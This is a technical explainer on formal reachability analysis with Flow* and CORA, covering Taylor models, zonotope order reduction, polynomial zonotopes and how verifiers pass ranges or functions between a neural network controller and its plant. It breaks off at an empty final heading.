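### A function of the initial state

A Taylor model describes how each later state depends on the starting state, while a box or a template polyhedron only bounds where the system may be. In the example dx/dt = −x, the state lies in [0.9, 1.1] before the first step and in [0.8143, 0.9956] after it. These ranges alone show only that the change is somewhere between a fall of 0.286 and a rise of 0.096. The Taylor model gives the change as −0.095x₀ plus the remainder, so the state falls by between 0.085 and 0.105 from every starting point.

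The same link matters in a closed loop because every command in the run is also a function of x₀, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out. A tool that passes Taylor models through the network's layers can preserve this link between state and command.

The image of a box under a polynomial can be curved, so a Taylor model can closely follow a set that bends into a crescent, which no convex set can do. If part of a flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set, an analyst can also work back to the starting states that might be responsible and examine only those. The Taylor models don't depend on any particular property, so Flow* saves them in a file and can later check a new unsafe set against them without solving the equation again.

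### Why remainders still wrap

The starting set is part of the polynomial, so a rotation does not enlarge it. A rotation does enlarge the remainder, because each step rotates and stretches it, and Taylor model arithmetic then puts a new upright box around the result. In the example of the rotating square, the remainder grows by a factor of 1.41 every 45 degrees and 16 every full turn. A remainder of 0.00001 would grow to 0.00016 after one turn and to about 0.66 after four, even if the later steps added no error.

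How much this matters depends on the plant. In the example dx/dt = −x, each step multiplies the old remainder by 0.905, so old errors fade. A plant that oscillates with little damping is harder to handle.

Preconditioning reduces the growth by changing the coordinates at every step. The solver writes the current set as c + Ay, where c is a point near its centre, A is an invertible matrix and each variable in y lies in [−1, 1]. Flow* offers identity preconditioning, which keeps the original axes, and QR preconditioning, which chooses perpendicular axes that turn with the flow. On the rotating square, the QR axes turn by 45 degrees at each step, and the box around the remainder keeps its size.

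Centring the variables at zero also narrows the remainder by itself. Chen multiplies two second-order Taylor models over x in [2, 4] and gets a remainder of width 413. Substituting x = 3 + y, with y in [−1, 1], reduces the width to 22.8 because the high powers of y stay small.

With symbolic remainders, the solver delays boxing by storing each past step's remainder separately, along with the product of the matrices that later steps have applied to it. When it needs bounds, it applies each product to its remainder and boxes the result once. On the rotating square, no remainder then grows by more than a factor of 1.41, however many turns follow. For a nonlinear plant, the matrix is the linear part of the step's polynomial, and the new remainder includes the effect of the nonlinear terms on old remainders. The list grows with each step, so a solver has to clear it now and then. For linear plants,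 Flow* 1.2 similarly stores the interval part as a support function, as SpaceEx would, and converts it to an interval only at the end.

### Adapting the step and the order

A fixed step and order must suit the most difficult stretch of the trajectory, so they waste time on the rest. Flow* can adjust either one while the other stays fixed. The user sets a permitted range and a maximum remainder. With adaptive steps, the program lengthens the step by 10 per cent as long as the maximum remainder passes the Picard check, and halves the step when it doesn't. With adaptive orders, it raises or lowers the order by one.

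Orders can also differ between variables. A clock needs only order 1, while a fast-changing variable in the same model may need order 6. Chen compared the options on the Brusselator (a chemical reaction model) and two chaotic systems. Each cell gives the running time and the width of the final interval for the first variable.

| System | Fixed | Adaptive step | Adaptive order | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
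| Brusselator | 15.9 s, 0.0096 | 4.7 s, 0.0113 | 5.4 s, 0.0162 | 5.1 s, 0.0173 |
| Lorenz | 767.5 s, 0.89 | 522.5 s, 1.40 | 436.6 s, 1.12 | 403.5 s, 1.12 |
| Rössler | 176.7 s, 1.40 | 143.9 s, 1.48 | 49.8 s, 1.58 | 44.5 s, 1.61 |

Every adaptive run was faster and less precise than the fixed one, and no single option was best in every case. For the Lorenz system, no setting can prevent the intervals from widening greatly, because nearby trajectories separate quickly. The initial intervals were only 0.002 wide, and the final interval was hundreds of times wider.

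When a result is too loose, Chen and colleagues recommend raising the order before shortening the step. They add that high orders may take too long in systems with more than six variables, where a larger cutoff threshold can help. The Picard check can fail if the initial set or the step is too large, which stops the analysis.

### Mode switches

In a hybrid automaton, Flow* must find the part of each Taylor model that satisfies a guard. Adding the guard as a side condition would be exact, but the arithmetic above works only on boxes of variables. The 2012 paper's solution, domain contraction, shrinks the box of starting states and times and leaves the polynomial alone. Suppose that during one step

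x₁ = −5x₀ + x₀t + [−0.1, 0.1] and x₂ = x₀t − t² + [−0.1, 0.1]

with x₀ in [−1, 0.01] and t in [0, 0.8], and that the guard is x₁ ≤ x₂. The terms x₀t cancel, which leaves t² ≤ 5x₀ + 0.2. Since x₀ is at most 0.01, t can be at most 0.5. Since t² is never negative, x₀ must be at least −0.04. (Chen and colleagues print −0.4, which is looser but still sound.) Most of the original box drops out. If nothing remains, the flowpipe piece doesn't touch the guard at all.

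Flow* tightens the bounds further by bisection, discarding end pieces that cannot meet the guard. The contracted model may still include states outside the guard. A second technique, range over-approximation, therefore converts the Taylor model to a zonotope, a support function or a template polyhedron, intersects that with the guard and converts the result back. Converting a zonotope to a Taylor model is exact because every zonotope is a first-order Taylor model.

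Several consecutive pieces of a flowpipe usually intersect the same guard. As in SpaceEx, there would soon be too many flowpipes if each piece started its own, so Flow* combines the pieces into a single box or parallelotope (a box with slanted sides). This enlarges the set and introduces new variables, so the set is no longer expressed in terms of the original starting state.

A sample-and-hold controller avoids most of this difficulty. Its commands change at known times, so the solver can evaluate the Taylor model at the end of each control period without computing an intersection. This preserves the model's dependence on the starting state from one period to the next.

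### Experiments from 2012 to 2015

Flow*'s developers ran the following tests, most of them on a desktop computer with a 2.8 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory. The times are useful for comparing methods but of little use for estimating how long the same analysis would take today.

The 2012 prototype completed 14 of 15 benchmark runs, while Ariadne, an earlier tool that divides the state space into cells, completed 6. Ariadne was faster on five of those six. The prototype's longest run, on a model of blood glucose control with nine modes and four variables, took 2,138 s for 360 minutes of model time, including 663 s for the guards. Its largest models had 12 variables. On one of them, a model of blood vessel growth, the prototype needed steps of 10⁻⁸ and covered a horizon of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ time units.

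By 2013 the glucose model, with a different safety property and order 4 instead of 9, took 1,655 s with fixed settings, 382 s with adaptive steps and 212 s with adaptive orders. Chen and colleagues found adaptive orders faster than adaptive steps on all 11 hybrid models they tested. The adaptive-order runs also used time steps two to five times longer than the fixed runs, so adapting the order doesn't explain the whole gain over fixed settings.

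Chen's thesis shows most clearly when Taylor models are worth the extra computation. On a predator-prey model with a single starting point, the interval-based solver VNODE-LP finished in under a second, while Flow* took 3.2 s and gave a looser result. When each starting value could vary by 0.1 either way, VNODE-LP failed and Flow* finished in 8.9 s. Splitting the initial set into small boxes helps VNODE-LP, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a nine-variable biological model, dividing each variable's range into four parts produced 262,144 boxes, which took VNODE-LP 39,924 s, while Flow* handled the whole set at once in 298 s.

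Flow* 1.2 added a faster method for linear plants, which made it a direct competitor to SpaceEx. Chen and colleagues chose the settings so that SpaceEx's final box contained the final set from Flow*. Times are in seconds, and a dash marks a run that exceeded 2,000 s.

| Model | Variables | Flow* 1.2 | LGG, box | LGG, octagon | STC, box | STC, octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered oscillator | 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
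| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 22 | 1.1 | 815 | 3.0 | 372 |
| Filtered oscillator | 34 | 106 | 3.6 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Helicopter with clock | 29 | 198 | 35 | – | 12 | 340 |

SpaceEx was 5 to 30 times faster than Flow* with box directions but slower with octagonal ones. SpaceEx is therefore the better choice for a linear plant and a property that needs only a few directions. The Taylor models take longer to compute, but an analyst can reuse them for properties in any direction.

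The same paper tested nonlinear plants of increasing size, using a circuit of resistors, diodes and capacitors. Computation time rose from 1.4 s with 2 variables to 402 s with 12, or 1,933 s when the input switched between modes. Limited memory kept the horizons to 2 and 2.5 time units. The developers had also softened the diodes' behaviour because the original equations were too stiff, meaning that they mixed very fast and very slow changes.

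### Flow* as a library

In work on neural network controllers, Flow* is now mostly a component that other tools, such as CROWN-Reach, call once per control period. MaRDI, a German portal for mathematical research data, also links it to *Verisig 2.0*, a verifier for neural network controllers that itself uses Taylor models. A package listed by JuliaHub lets Julia programs run Flow* and read its output, but only for plants without mode switches. JuliaReach has its own Taylor-model solver.

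For each control period, the calling tool gives Flow* the plant's equation, a Taylor model of the current states, the possible commands and the settings. Flow* returns a flowpipe for the period and a Taylor model of the states at the end of the period. If the tool adds the command as a constant state variable, as an analyst can in SpaceEx, the polynomial shows how each later state depends on the command.

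A single variable cannot represent a disturbance that changes during the period, so Chen replaces the disturbance with its interval wherever it appears in the equation. If the Picard check succeeds with that interval, the enclosure covers every continuous course the disturbance could take within its bounds. The enclosure is wider as a result, because the interval contains no information about how the disturbance at one moment relates to the next.

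Version 2.1.0 of the stand-alone Flow* program appeared in March 2017 and was still the latest release more than two years later. Closed-loop tools may depend on a particular copy of the Flow* library, so the version specified in the tool's instructions is the safest one to install. Flow* does its interval arithmetic with MPFR, a library for high-precision numbers with controlled rounding, so the remainders also cover rounding errors.

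## Nonlinear plants with CORA: linearisation, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

For each time step, CORA replaces the plant's nonlinear equation with a simpler one, whereas Flow* approximates the equation's solution. CORA then bounds the difference between the two equations and treats it as a disturbance. In the basic version the simpler equation is linear, so CORA can reuse most of the method for linear plants. It stores the reachable sets as zonotopes or, for strongly nonlinear plants, as polynomial zonotopes.

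### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1 }

Each generator g contributes the line segment from −g to g, and the zonotope is the Minkowski sum of these segments, shifted to c. A box is a zonotope whose generators all lie along the axes.

In the CORA manual, Althoff and colleagues draw a zonotope in the plane with centre (1, 1) and generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). The first two generators give a square standing on one corner. The third stretches it by one unit each to the left and right, which makes a hexagon of area 16 with corners (−2, 1), (0, −1), (2, −1), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3).

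The two operations that a linear plant needs at every step are exact and take little computation:

- To apply a matrix M, multiply the centre and each generator by M.
- To form the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, add the centres and join the two lists of generators.

A rotation therefore only turns the generators. After one full turn, the square stored as a zonotope is unchanged, whereas the same square stored as a box grew to 16 times its width.

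The support function of a zonotope is just as simple to compute. In direction d it is d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|. For the hexagon and d = (1, 2), this gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, the value of d·x at the corner (2, 3). An analyst can check the gap between two cars with one such sum and, unlike in SpaceEx, does not have to choose the direction before the analysis.

### Why generators accumulate, and what reduction costs

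The list of generators grows with every set the solver adds. Suppose the cruise-control plant, which has six variables, starts from a box with six generators, and the solver adds an error box with six more at every step. With ten steps per control period, the 5 s horizon takes 500 steps, and the last set has 3,006 generators. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by the number of variables, so it rises from 1 to 501.

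CORA therefore sets an upper limit on the order. When a set exceeds the limit, CORA encloses it in a zonotope with fewer generators. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) sorts the common ways of doing this into two groups. Boxing methods, including CORA's default, replace the surplus generators with a box around them. Absorption methods lengthen some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus.

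The hexagon has three generators and an area of 16. Boxing reduces it to two generators and gives the upright rectangle from −2 to 4 horizontally and −1 to 3 vertically, which has an area of 24, 50% larger than the hexagon. Absorbing the generator (1, 0) instead means writing it as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1) and lengthening each of those generators by half. This gives a tilted square with an area of 18, 12.5% larger than the hexagon.

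Absorption is not always better, because how much it widens the bounds also depends on how the plant moves the set next. If the plant is about to rotate the set by 45 degrees, boxing the generator (1, 1) first doubles the sum of its half-widths after the rotation, from 1.41 to 2.83. Boxing (1, 0) changes nothing, since that generator already lies along an axis. Repeated boxing brings back the wrapping effect, and with an order limit of 1 a boxing method puts a new box around the set at every step.

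RAZeR, a method by Krsmanović and colleagues, uses the linear map of the next step to decide whether to box or absorb each surplus generator. They tested it in CORA on eleven nonlinear scenarios with order limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20. In almost all of them, RAZeR gave a tighter final set than any of four established methods, and the analysis took on average 10 per cent longer than with the best of the four. Some runs with the established methods failed because the sets exploded, so the choice of reduction method can decide whether an analysis finishes, even with the same plant and time step. RAZeR did worse on two benchmarks, ROBE and JET, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to poor predictions of the next map.

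### Conservative linearisation

For a nonlinear plant dx/dt = f(x, u), CORA combines the state and the input into one vector z and expands f around a point z*. The linear terms stay in the simplified equation. Everything else is the Lagrange remainder, which for each component of f equals

½ (z − z*)ᵀ H(ξ) (z − z*)

where H contains the second derivatives of that component and ξ is some point between z and z*. Since ξ is unknown, CORA bounds the expression over every point that the set occupies during the step. That set is not yet known either, so CORA has to guess and check:

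1. Linearise f at z*.
2. Guess a set L̄ that should contain the remainder.
3. Solve the linear equation over the whole step, with L̄ as an additional uncertain input.
4. Bound the remainder over the states just computed. Call the result L.
5. If L is not inside L̄, enlarge L̄ and go back to the third step. After several failures, split the set and continue with the parts.
6. If L is inside L̄, solve the linear equation again with the smaller set L, and start the next time step from the result.

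The equation dx/dt = −x² can be followed by hand. Let x start in [0.9, 1.1] and let the step be 0.1. Linearising at 1 gives

dx/dt = 1 − 2x − w, with w = (x − 1)²

On the initial set, w is at most 0.01, which is a natural first guess. But during the step the state can fall to about 0.83, where w is three times as large. A guess that covers [0.8, 1.1] must allow w up to 0.04. The table shows both guesses, with the linear equation solved exactly.

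| Assumed maximum of w | States during the step | Maximum of w on those states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8266 to 1.1 | 0.0301 | Guess too small |
| 0.04 | 0.8239 to 1.1 | 0.0311 | Guess accepted |
| 0.0311 | 0.8247 to 1.1 | not needed | Final answer |

At the end of the step, the computed states lie between 0.8247 and 0.9912, while the exact solution, x₀/(1 + x₀t), lies between 0.8257 and 0.9910. The first row shows why the check is essential. Without it, the lowest computed state would be 0.8266, and the flowpipe would miss states that the plant reaches.

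Checking a guess for the remainder against a set computed from that same guess is sound because trajectories are continuous. As long as a trajectory stays in the computed set, its remainder lies within the guess, and as long as the remainder lies within the guess, the trajectory stays in the computed set, so there is no first moment at which it could leave. The Picard check in Flow* also validates a guess by feeding it back into the computation.

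The expansion point matters too. Linearising at 0.95, the middle of [0.8, 1.1], would reduce the largest neglected term from 0.04 to 0.0225.

The remainder grows with the square of the distance from the expansion point, so halving the width of a set cuts the remainder to about a quarter. This is why splitting helps, and why linearisation works well on weakly nonlinear plants. In the cruise-control plant, linearising the drag term at the middle of a speed range 2 m/s wide gives an acceleration error of at most 0.0001 m/s².

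Like SpaceEx, CORA needs a margin for the curvature of trajectories within a step. Althoff's tutorial, *Build Your Own Reachability Analyzer with CORA*, derives a bound on the gap between the true curve and the straight line joining its ends. The leading term is the matrix (Aτ)²/2 multiplied by the interval [−¼, 0]. This is at most a quarter of the leading term in Le Guernic and Girard's margin, and it has a separate value for each variable.

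### Keeping the quadratic terms

For strongly nonlinear plants, the second-order remainder can be too large. Conservative polynomialisation keeps the quadratic terms, and optionally higher-order ones, in the simplified equation, so only the terms above those go into the remainder. For dx/dt = −x², a second-order expansion is exact, so the remainder is zero.

A quadratic differential equation has no general solution formula, so CORA still solves a linear problem at each step. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) gives the current form of the algorithm. It evaluates the quadratic terms on the set at the start of the step and keeps the result as a function of the starting state. It treats only the change in those terms during the step as an uncertain input.

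The benefit depends on the step length. In the example, with a step of 0.1, the quadratic term changes by −0.010 to +0.020, depending on the trajectory, so the uncertain input is about as wide as under linearisation. With a step of 0.01, the change is between −0.0023 and +0.0017. The uncertain input is then about 0.004 wide at best, compared with 0.012 under linearisation, where the whole term stays uncertain however short the step.

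Quadratic terms also bend sets. If x ranges over [−1, 1] and y = x², the points (x, y) form an arc of a parabola. The enclosing zonotope that CORA would compute is the whole rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which includes points far from the arc, such as (0, 1), and loses the relation y = x². If a later step computes y − x² from the rectangle, the result is the interval [−1, 1], although the true value is always 0. Polynomialisation therefore needs a set representation that can describe curved sets.

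### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope adds products and powers of shared factors to the definition of a zonotope:

PZ = { c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ, with every α and β between −1 and 1 }

Each mᵢ is a monomial such as α₁, α₂² or α₁³α₂. The generators gᵢ are called dependent because one factor α can appear in several monomials and so move several generators at once. The independent generators hⱼ each have their own factor β and together form an ordinary zonotope, which usually holds the accumulated errors. Computations on the dependent part are exact but slower than those on the independent part, which often add error.

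Althoff and colleagues give this example in the plane:

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

Replacing each monomial with its own factor turns this set into a zonotope whose first coordinate ranges from −2 to 10. In the polynomial zonotope, that coordinate ranges only from 0 to 10. A value of −2 would require α₁, α₂ and α₁³α₂ all to equal −1, but α₁³α₂ is +1 when α₁ and α₂ are both −1.

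The next table lists which operations CORA computes exactly for four of its set types. A constrained polynomial zonotope is a polynomial zonotope whose factors α must also satisfy polynomial equations.

| Set type | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Quadratic map | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclosed | exact | enclosed | enclosed | exact |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | enclosed | enclosed | enclosed |
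| Polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | exact* | exact* | not listed |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | exact* | exact* | exact* |

The asterisk means that the operation is exact only without independent generators.

Even an exact Minkowski sum can be too large when the quantities being added depend on each other. If x lies in [−1, 1], the Minkowski sum of the ranges of x and −x is [−2, 2], because it pairs every value of one with every value of the other. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore define a second operation, exact addition. Each dependent factor has an identification number, and exact addition treats factors with the same number as the same quantity, so x + (−x) is 0. Their algorithm uses it to add the linear and quadratic parts of the solution, which both depend on the same starting state.

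The first version of polynomial zonotopes, from 2013, stored a generator for every possible monomial up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that is 30,045,015 generators, even for a set that needs only one. CORA uses Kochdumper and Althoff's sparse version, which stores only the monomials that occur, with their exponents in a separate matrix.

Even so, quadratic maps make the sets grow quickly. Squaring a set with 60 generators produces 3,600 products, or 1,830 after merging those with the same monomial. CORA then has to reduce the order, as it does for ordinary zonotopes. It encloses the shortest dependent and independent generators in a zonotope, simplifies that zonotope and adds it to the independent part.

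Over many steps the independent part grows relative to the dependent part, and the polynomial zonotope gradually loses its advantage over a plain zonotope. When the ratio of the two parts' volumes passes a threshold, CORA can restructure the set by enclosing the independent generators in a simpler zonotope and giving each of that zonotope's generators a new dependent factor. This adds some error immediately, but later quadratic maps can track the new factors exactly, which is meant to avoid a larger error.

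Kochdumper and Althoff prove that any set described by a Taylor model can be converted into a polynomial zonotope without loss. The variables of the polynomial become dependent factors, and the remainder interval becomes a set of independent generators along the axes. Independent generators can also point in other directions, so a linear map can rotate the accumulated error without enclosing it in a new axis-aligned box.

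### Where Taylor expansion stops helping

Both of CORA's nonlinear methods use Taylor expansion, which is most accurate near the point of expansion. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, examine the case where the set is wide. Some functions that are smooth on the real numbers become infinite at certain complex numbers, called poles. The Taylor series of such a function converges only up to the distance of the nearest pole. For 1/(1 + 25x²), the poles are 0.2 from the origin, so a series around 0 cannot cover [−1, 1], however many terms it has.

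On that interval, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 with its remainder gave an enclosure 30 million times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function over the whole interval instead of around one point, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

The limit does not affect drag proportional to v², which has no poles. For polynomial plants, the two kinds of expansion gave identical results in all 280 of Xie and Alanwar's paired runs. The limit matters for plants whose equations contain fractions, such as orbital gravity, and for the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. The tests used discrete-time maps, so they do not measure how much CORA's flowpipes for continuous plants would gain. They suggest that an analyst should split a wide set before raising the order of the expansion when the function has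 nearby poles.

Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope can represent the graph of a sigmoid exactly, because the graph does not satisfy any polynomial equation. An error term is therefore unavoidable whenever a plant or its controller contains a sigmoid.

### Settings in the 2026 version

The manual warns that badly chosen settings can make the result uselessly loose even if good settings would give a tight one. The main settings for nonlinear plants are these:

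| Setting | What it determines | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | Length of each step | Fewer steps, larger remainder |
| Taylor terms | Terms kept in the series for the matrix exponential | Smaller error in the exponential |
| Zonotope order | Limit on generators per variable | Tighter sets, more computation |
| Tensor order | Order of the expansion of f (2 or 3 recommended) | Smaller remainder, more derivatives to bound |
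| Error order | Zonotope order used when computing the remainder | Tighter remainder, many more products |
| Maximum error | Remainder above which CORA splits the set | Fewer splits |

At tensor order 2, the second-order terms form the remainder. At order 3, CORA evaluates those terms separately, leaving only the third-order terms in the remainder. The maximum allowed error is infinite by default, so the error never triggers a split.

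The number of Taylor terms seldom limits accuracy. For dx/dt = −x² linearised at 1, the matrix A is the number −2. With a step of 0.1 and four terms, Althoff's formula bounds the error of the exponential by about 0.000003, far below the linearisation remainder of 0.03.

Althoff's tutorial also gives a full set of values for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose equations contain many products of sines and cosines. Three simple feedback controllers must raise it from 0 to 1 m within 5 s. The initial uncertainty is 0.4 m in each position and 0.4 m/s in each velocity. Althoff uses a time step of 0.1 s, four Taylor terms, a zonotope order of 50 and a tensor order of 2. In 12 dimensions, a zonotope order of 50 allows up to 600 generators per set. Before computing the remainder, he reduces the order to 1, which leaves 12 generators.

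CORA can also tune its settings automatically. For linear plants, *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) proves that its algorithm finishes with a total error below a user-set bound, provided it can skip order reduction. CORA's default bound is one hundredth of the longest side of the box around the initial set. For nonlinear plants, linearisation and polynomialisation each have an adaptive variant that needs none of the settings in the table. The manual recommends the adaptive algorithm for linear plants, and polynomialisation with polynomial zonotopes for strongly nonlinear ones.

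### Other plants, model files and the closed loop

CORA also accepts plants with uncertain parameters, such as a mass known only within a range. Linearisation handles these directly, but polynomialisation does not yet support them. The manual's workaround is to treat a constant parameter as an extra state variable, like the command in SpaceEx, and a varying one as an uncertain input.

In hybrid systems the difficult operation is again the intersection with a guard, since the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. CORA offers seven methods for handling it. One converts the sets to polytopes, intersects those with the guard and encloses the result in a rotated box. Another scales the plant's speed by its distance from the guard, so that the set is almost flat when it arrives and can often cross in a single step. For systems made of several hybrid automata, CORA builds each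 combination of modes only when the flowpipe reaches it. Fifteen components with ten modes each have 10¹⁵ combinations, most of which are never reached. This works only for components with linear equations.

For nonlinear plants, CORA can also compute inner approximations, which contain only states that the system can reach. If an inner approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the property is falsified. When checking whether one set lies inside another, earlier versions of CORA returned "false" both when the set was not contained and when CORA could not decide. The 2026 version also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases. This matters particularly for polynomial zonotopes, for which CORA has only approximate containment checks. Other new features include reachset conformance, which compares a model with measured data.

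CORA needs several paid MATLAB toolboxes, including those for symbolic mathematics and optimisation. Importing a network from an ONNX file needs the Deep Learning Toolbox and its ONNX converter. Althoff and colleagues tested the 2026 version with MATLAB R2024b and warn that numerical results may vary between MATLAB versions. For repeatable results, they provide a Docker file that sets up CORA and its dependencies. CORA can import SpaceEx models, including those with nonlinear equations, and export its own models to the same format. The CORA/SX extension brings CORA's basic nonlinear algorithm to SpaceEx in C++.

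To set up a closed loop, the user gives CORA a plant, a network and a control period. The plant can belong to any of CORA's continuous classes and keeps its usual settings. If the network has N outputs, CORA takes the first N inputs of the plant as commands and treats the rest as disturbances, so the model file must list the command inputs first. The control period and the time step of the analysis are separate settings.

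## Passing a range or passing a function between network and plant

At the start of every control period, the network analysis takes the current states and computes the commands for the plant solver. The main design choice in a closed-loop tool is how to represent these states and commands when passing them between the two parts.

Wang and colleagues divide the existing tools into two groups. In a range approach, the network analysis receives only a set of states and returns only a set of commands. A functional approach passes both the state and the command as approximate functions of the initial state, each with an error bound, so the plant solver can track which command belongs to which initial state.

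Range approaches are easy to build from existing, well-engineered parts and easy to prove correct, and they often do well on simple problems. However, their error can build up quickly when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Functional approaches usually give tighter sets and handle larger initial sets and longer horizons, but they are slow because they compute with polynomials in many variables.

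Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, make almost the same distinction, between "input-output" and functional approaches.

### A loop with one state variable

A very small example shows what a range loses. The plant is dx/dt = u, the control period is 0.5, and the network has two hidden neurons:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

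This equals −x for every x. During one period the plant therefore moves at the constant speed −xₖ, where xₖ is the state at the latest reading, and

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5xₖ = 0.5xₖ

The state halves every period. From any start in [−1, 1], it is within about 0.001 of zero after ten periods.

Now let a range approach analyse the same loop. If the state lies in [−r, r], each neuron's output lies between 0 and r, so the command lies in [−r, r]. This range is exact. The plant solver then has to allow for every command in the range at every state in the set, and the new bound is

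r + 0.5r = 1.5r

After ten periods the computed set is about ±57.7.

The growth comes from pairs of state and command that never occur. At x = 1 the network always commands −1, but the range also contains +1, which pushes the state further out. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller as an adversary, which is accurate here because ±57.7 is exactly how far the plant could go if it received the worst command in the range every time.

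Reading the state more often widens the bound. With a control period of 0.1, the bound after the same 5 time units is about ±117, and it approaches ±e⁵, about ±148, as the period shrinks towards zero.

### The same loop with a function

A functional approach needs an approximation of the network. Suppose the analysis returns u = −x + e, where the error e is at most 0.01 in size. The tool stores the state as

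xₖ = 0.5ᵏx₀ + (an error of at most rₖ)

Substituting this into the approximation gives the command as −0.5ᵏx₀ plus an error of at most rₖ + 0.01. Both expressions contain the same x₀, so the x₀ terms combine and the main part of the state halves, as it should.

What happens to the errors depends on how the tool stores them. If it puts each in its own interval, it forgets that the command contains the state's error with the sign reversed. The two then add up in the worst way:

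rₖ₊₁ = rₖ + 0.5(rₖ + 0.01) = 1.5rₖ + 0.005

The factor of 1.5 is back, although it now applies only to the error. Starting from zero, the error reaches about 0.57 after ten periods. If the tool instead keeps the linear map that acts on each old error, the state's error and its copy in the command partly cancel:

rₖ₊₁ = 0.5rₖ + 0.005

This never exceeds 0.01. The table gives the resulting bound on |x|, including the part that depends on x₀.

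| Periods | True bound | Range | Function, error re-boxed | Function, error kept symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.568 | 0.011 |

With re-boxing, the bound shrinks for five periods and then starts to grow. A better approximation of the network only postpones the growth. When the approximation error is cut from 0.01 to 0.0001, the resulting error takes about eleven more periods to reach the same size.

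Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, apply the substitution to real networks. In each period they fit a polynomial P(x) to the network over a box around the current states and bound the error. They then substitute the Taylor model of the current state for x, which turns the command into a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder. They say this keeps the dependencies only partially, because the remainder is an interval.

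Wang and colleagues reduce the loss inside the network by keeping the remainders symbolic from layer to layer. But their published algorithm converts the remainder back to an interval at the network's output. This conversion still discards the link between the state's error and the command's error, so a version of the 1.5 recurrence can return.

### Why a tight output range is not enough

The network's output range was already exact in every period, so a better verifier could not have reduced the ±57.7.

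A much cruder analysis of the network can even do better, provided it keeps the link to the state. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give a standard linear enclosure of the ReLU. For an input between −r and r, it is

ReLU(x) = x/2 + r/4, with an error of at most r/4

Applying this to both neurons gives u = −x with an error of at most r/2. The range of this approximation allows commands up to 1.5r, 50% more than the true maximum. Passing the function to the plant instead gives xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ with an error of at most r/4, so the bound is multiplied by 0.75 each period if the tool keeps all the errors symbolic. After ten periods it is ±0.056, about a thousand times tighter than the bound from passing the exact range.

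Wang and colleagues compared their tool, POLAR-Express, which passes functions between network and plant, with a baseline that passes only output ranges. The baseline joined Flow* to α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier. Across 29 combinations of plant and network, it proved no property and disproved two. It was also slow, because wide sets slow down the plant solver. On a version of the cruise-control problem, it ran for 1,806 s without an answer, while POLAR-Express took under 3 s.

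CROWN-type methods compute linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs, and the problem arises because the baseline reduces these bounds to an interval before passing them on. A tool can keep the linear bounds instead. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) alternates between CROWN for the controller and Taylor-model flowpipes for the plant, using Taylor models as the common representation.

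The function also doesn't have to be expressed in terms of the initial state. Jafarpour and colleagues store only boxes, but they insert linear bounds on the network into the plant's equation before computing the next box. In the scalar loop, computing a new box every period and using u = −x + e gives the recurrence r → 0.5r + 0.005, which is as good as the symbolic version. With several state variables, re-boxing loses the relations between them and the wrapping effect returns, but the method takes little computation. They applied it to a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

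### When a range is enough

The scalar plant is a hard case for a range because it has no damping of its own, and only the controller brings it back to zero. Suppose instead that the plant is

dx/dt = −ax + u

with the same network and control period. If the analysis treats u as an independent range, the bound is multiplied each period by

e^(−0.5a) + (1 − e^(−0.5a))/a

This factor is below 1 exactly when a > 1, meaning the plant's damping is stronger than the controller's gain. With a = 3 the factor is about 0.48, and the computed set shrinks to less than ±0.001 in ten periods. The true factor is about 0.04 in magnitude, so passing a range still overestimates the set, but the result is tight enough for most properties.

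A range is therefore adequate for a plant stable enough to settle even if the controller pushed it the wrong way, but many plants are given a controller because they lack that stability.

Short horizons and small initial sets also help. After two periods, the original loop has a bound of ±2.25, which may be tight enough if the unsafe set is far away. An initial interval of ±0.001 around its centre grows to only ±0.058 in ten periods. However, covering [−1, 1] would take a thousand such intervals, and each grows at the same rate.

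Passing a range is a sensible first choice when the tools are already available and the horizon covers only a few control periods. If the computed sets widen steadily while simulated trajectories converge, the likely cause is the lost dependency between the plant state and the control input, and a tighter output range will probably not fix the problem.

### Are polynomial zonotopes ranges or functions?

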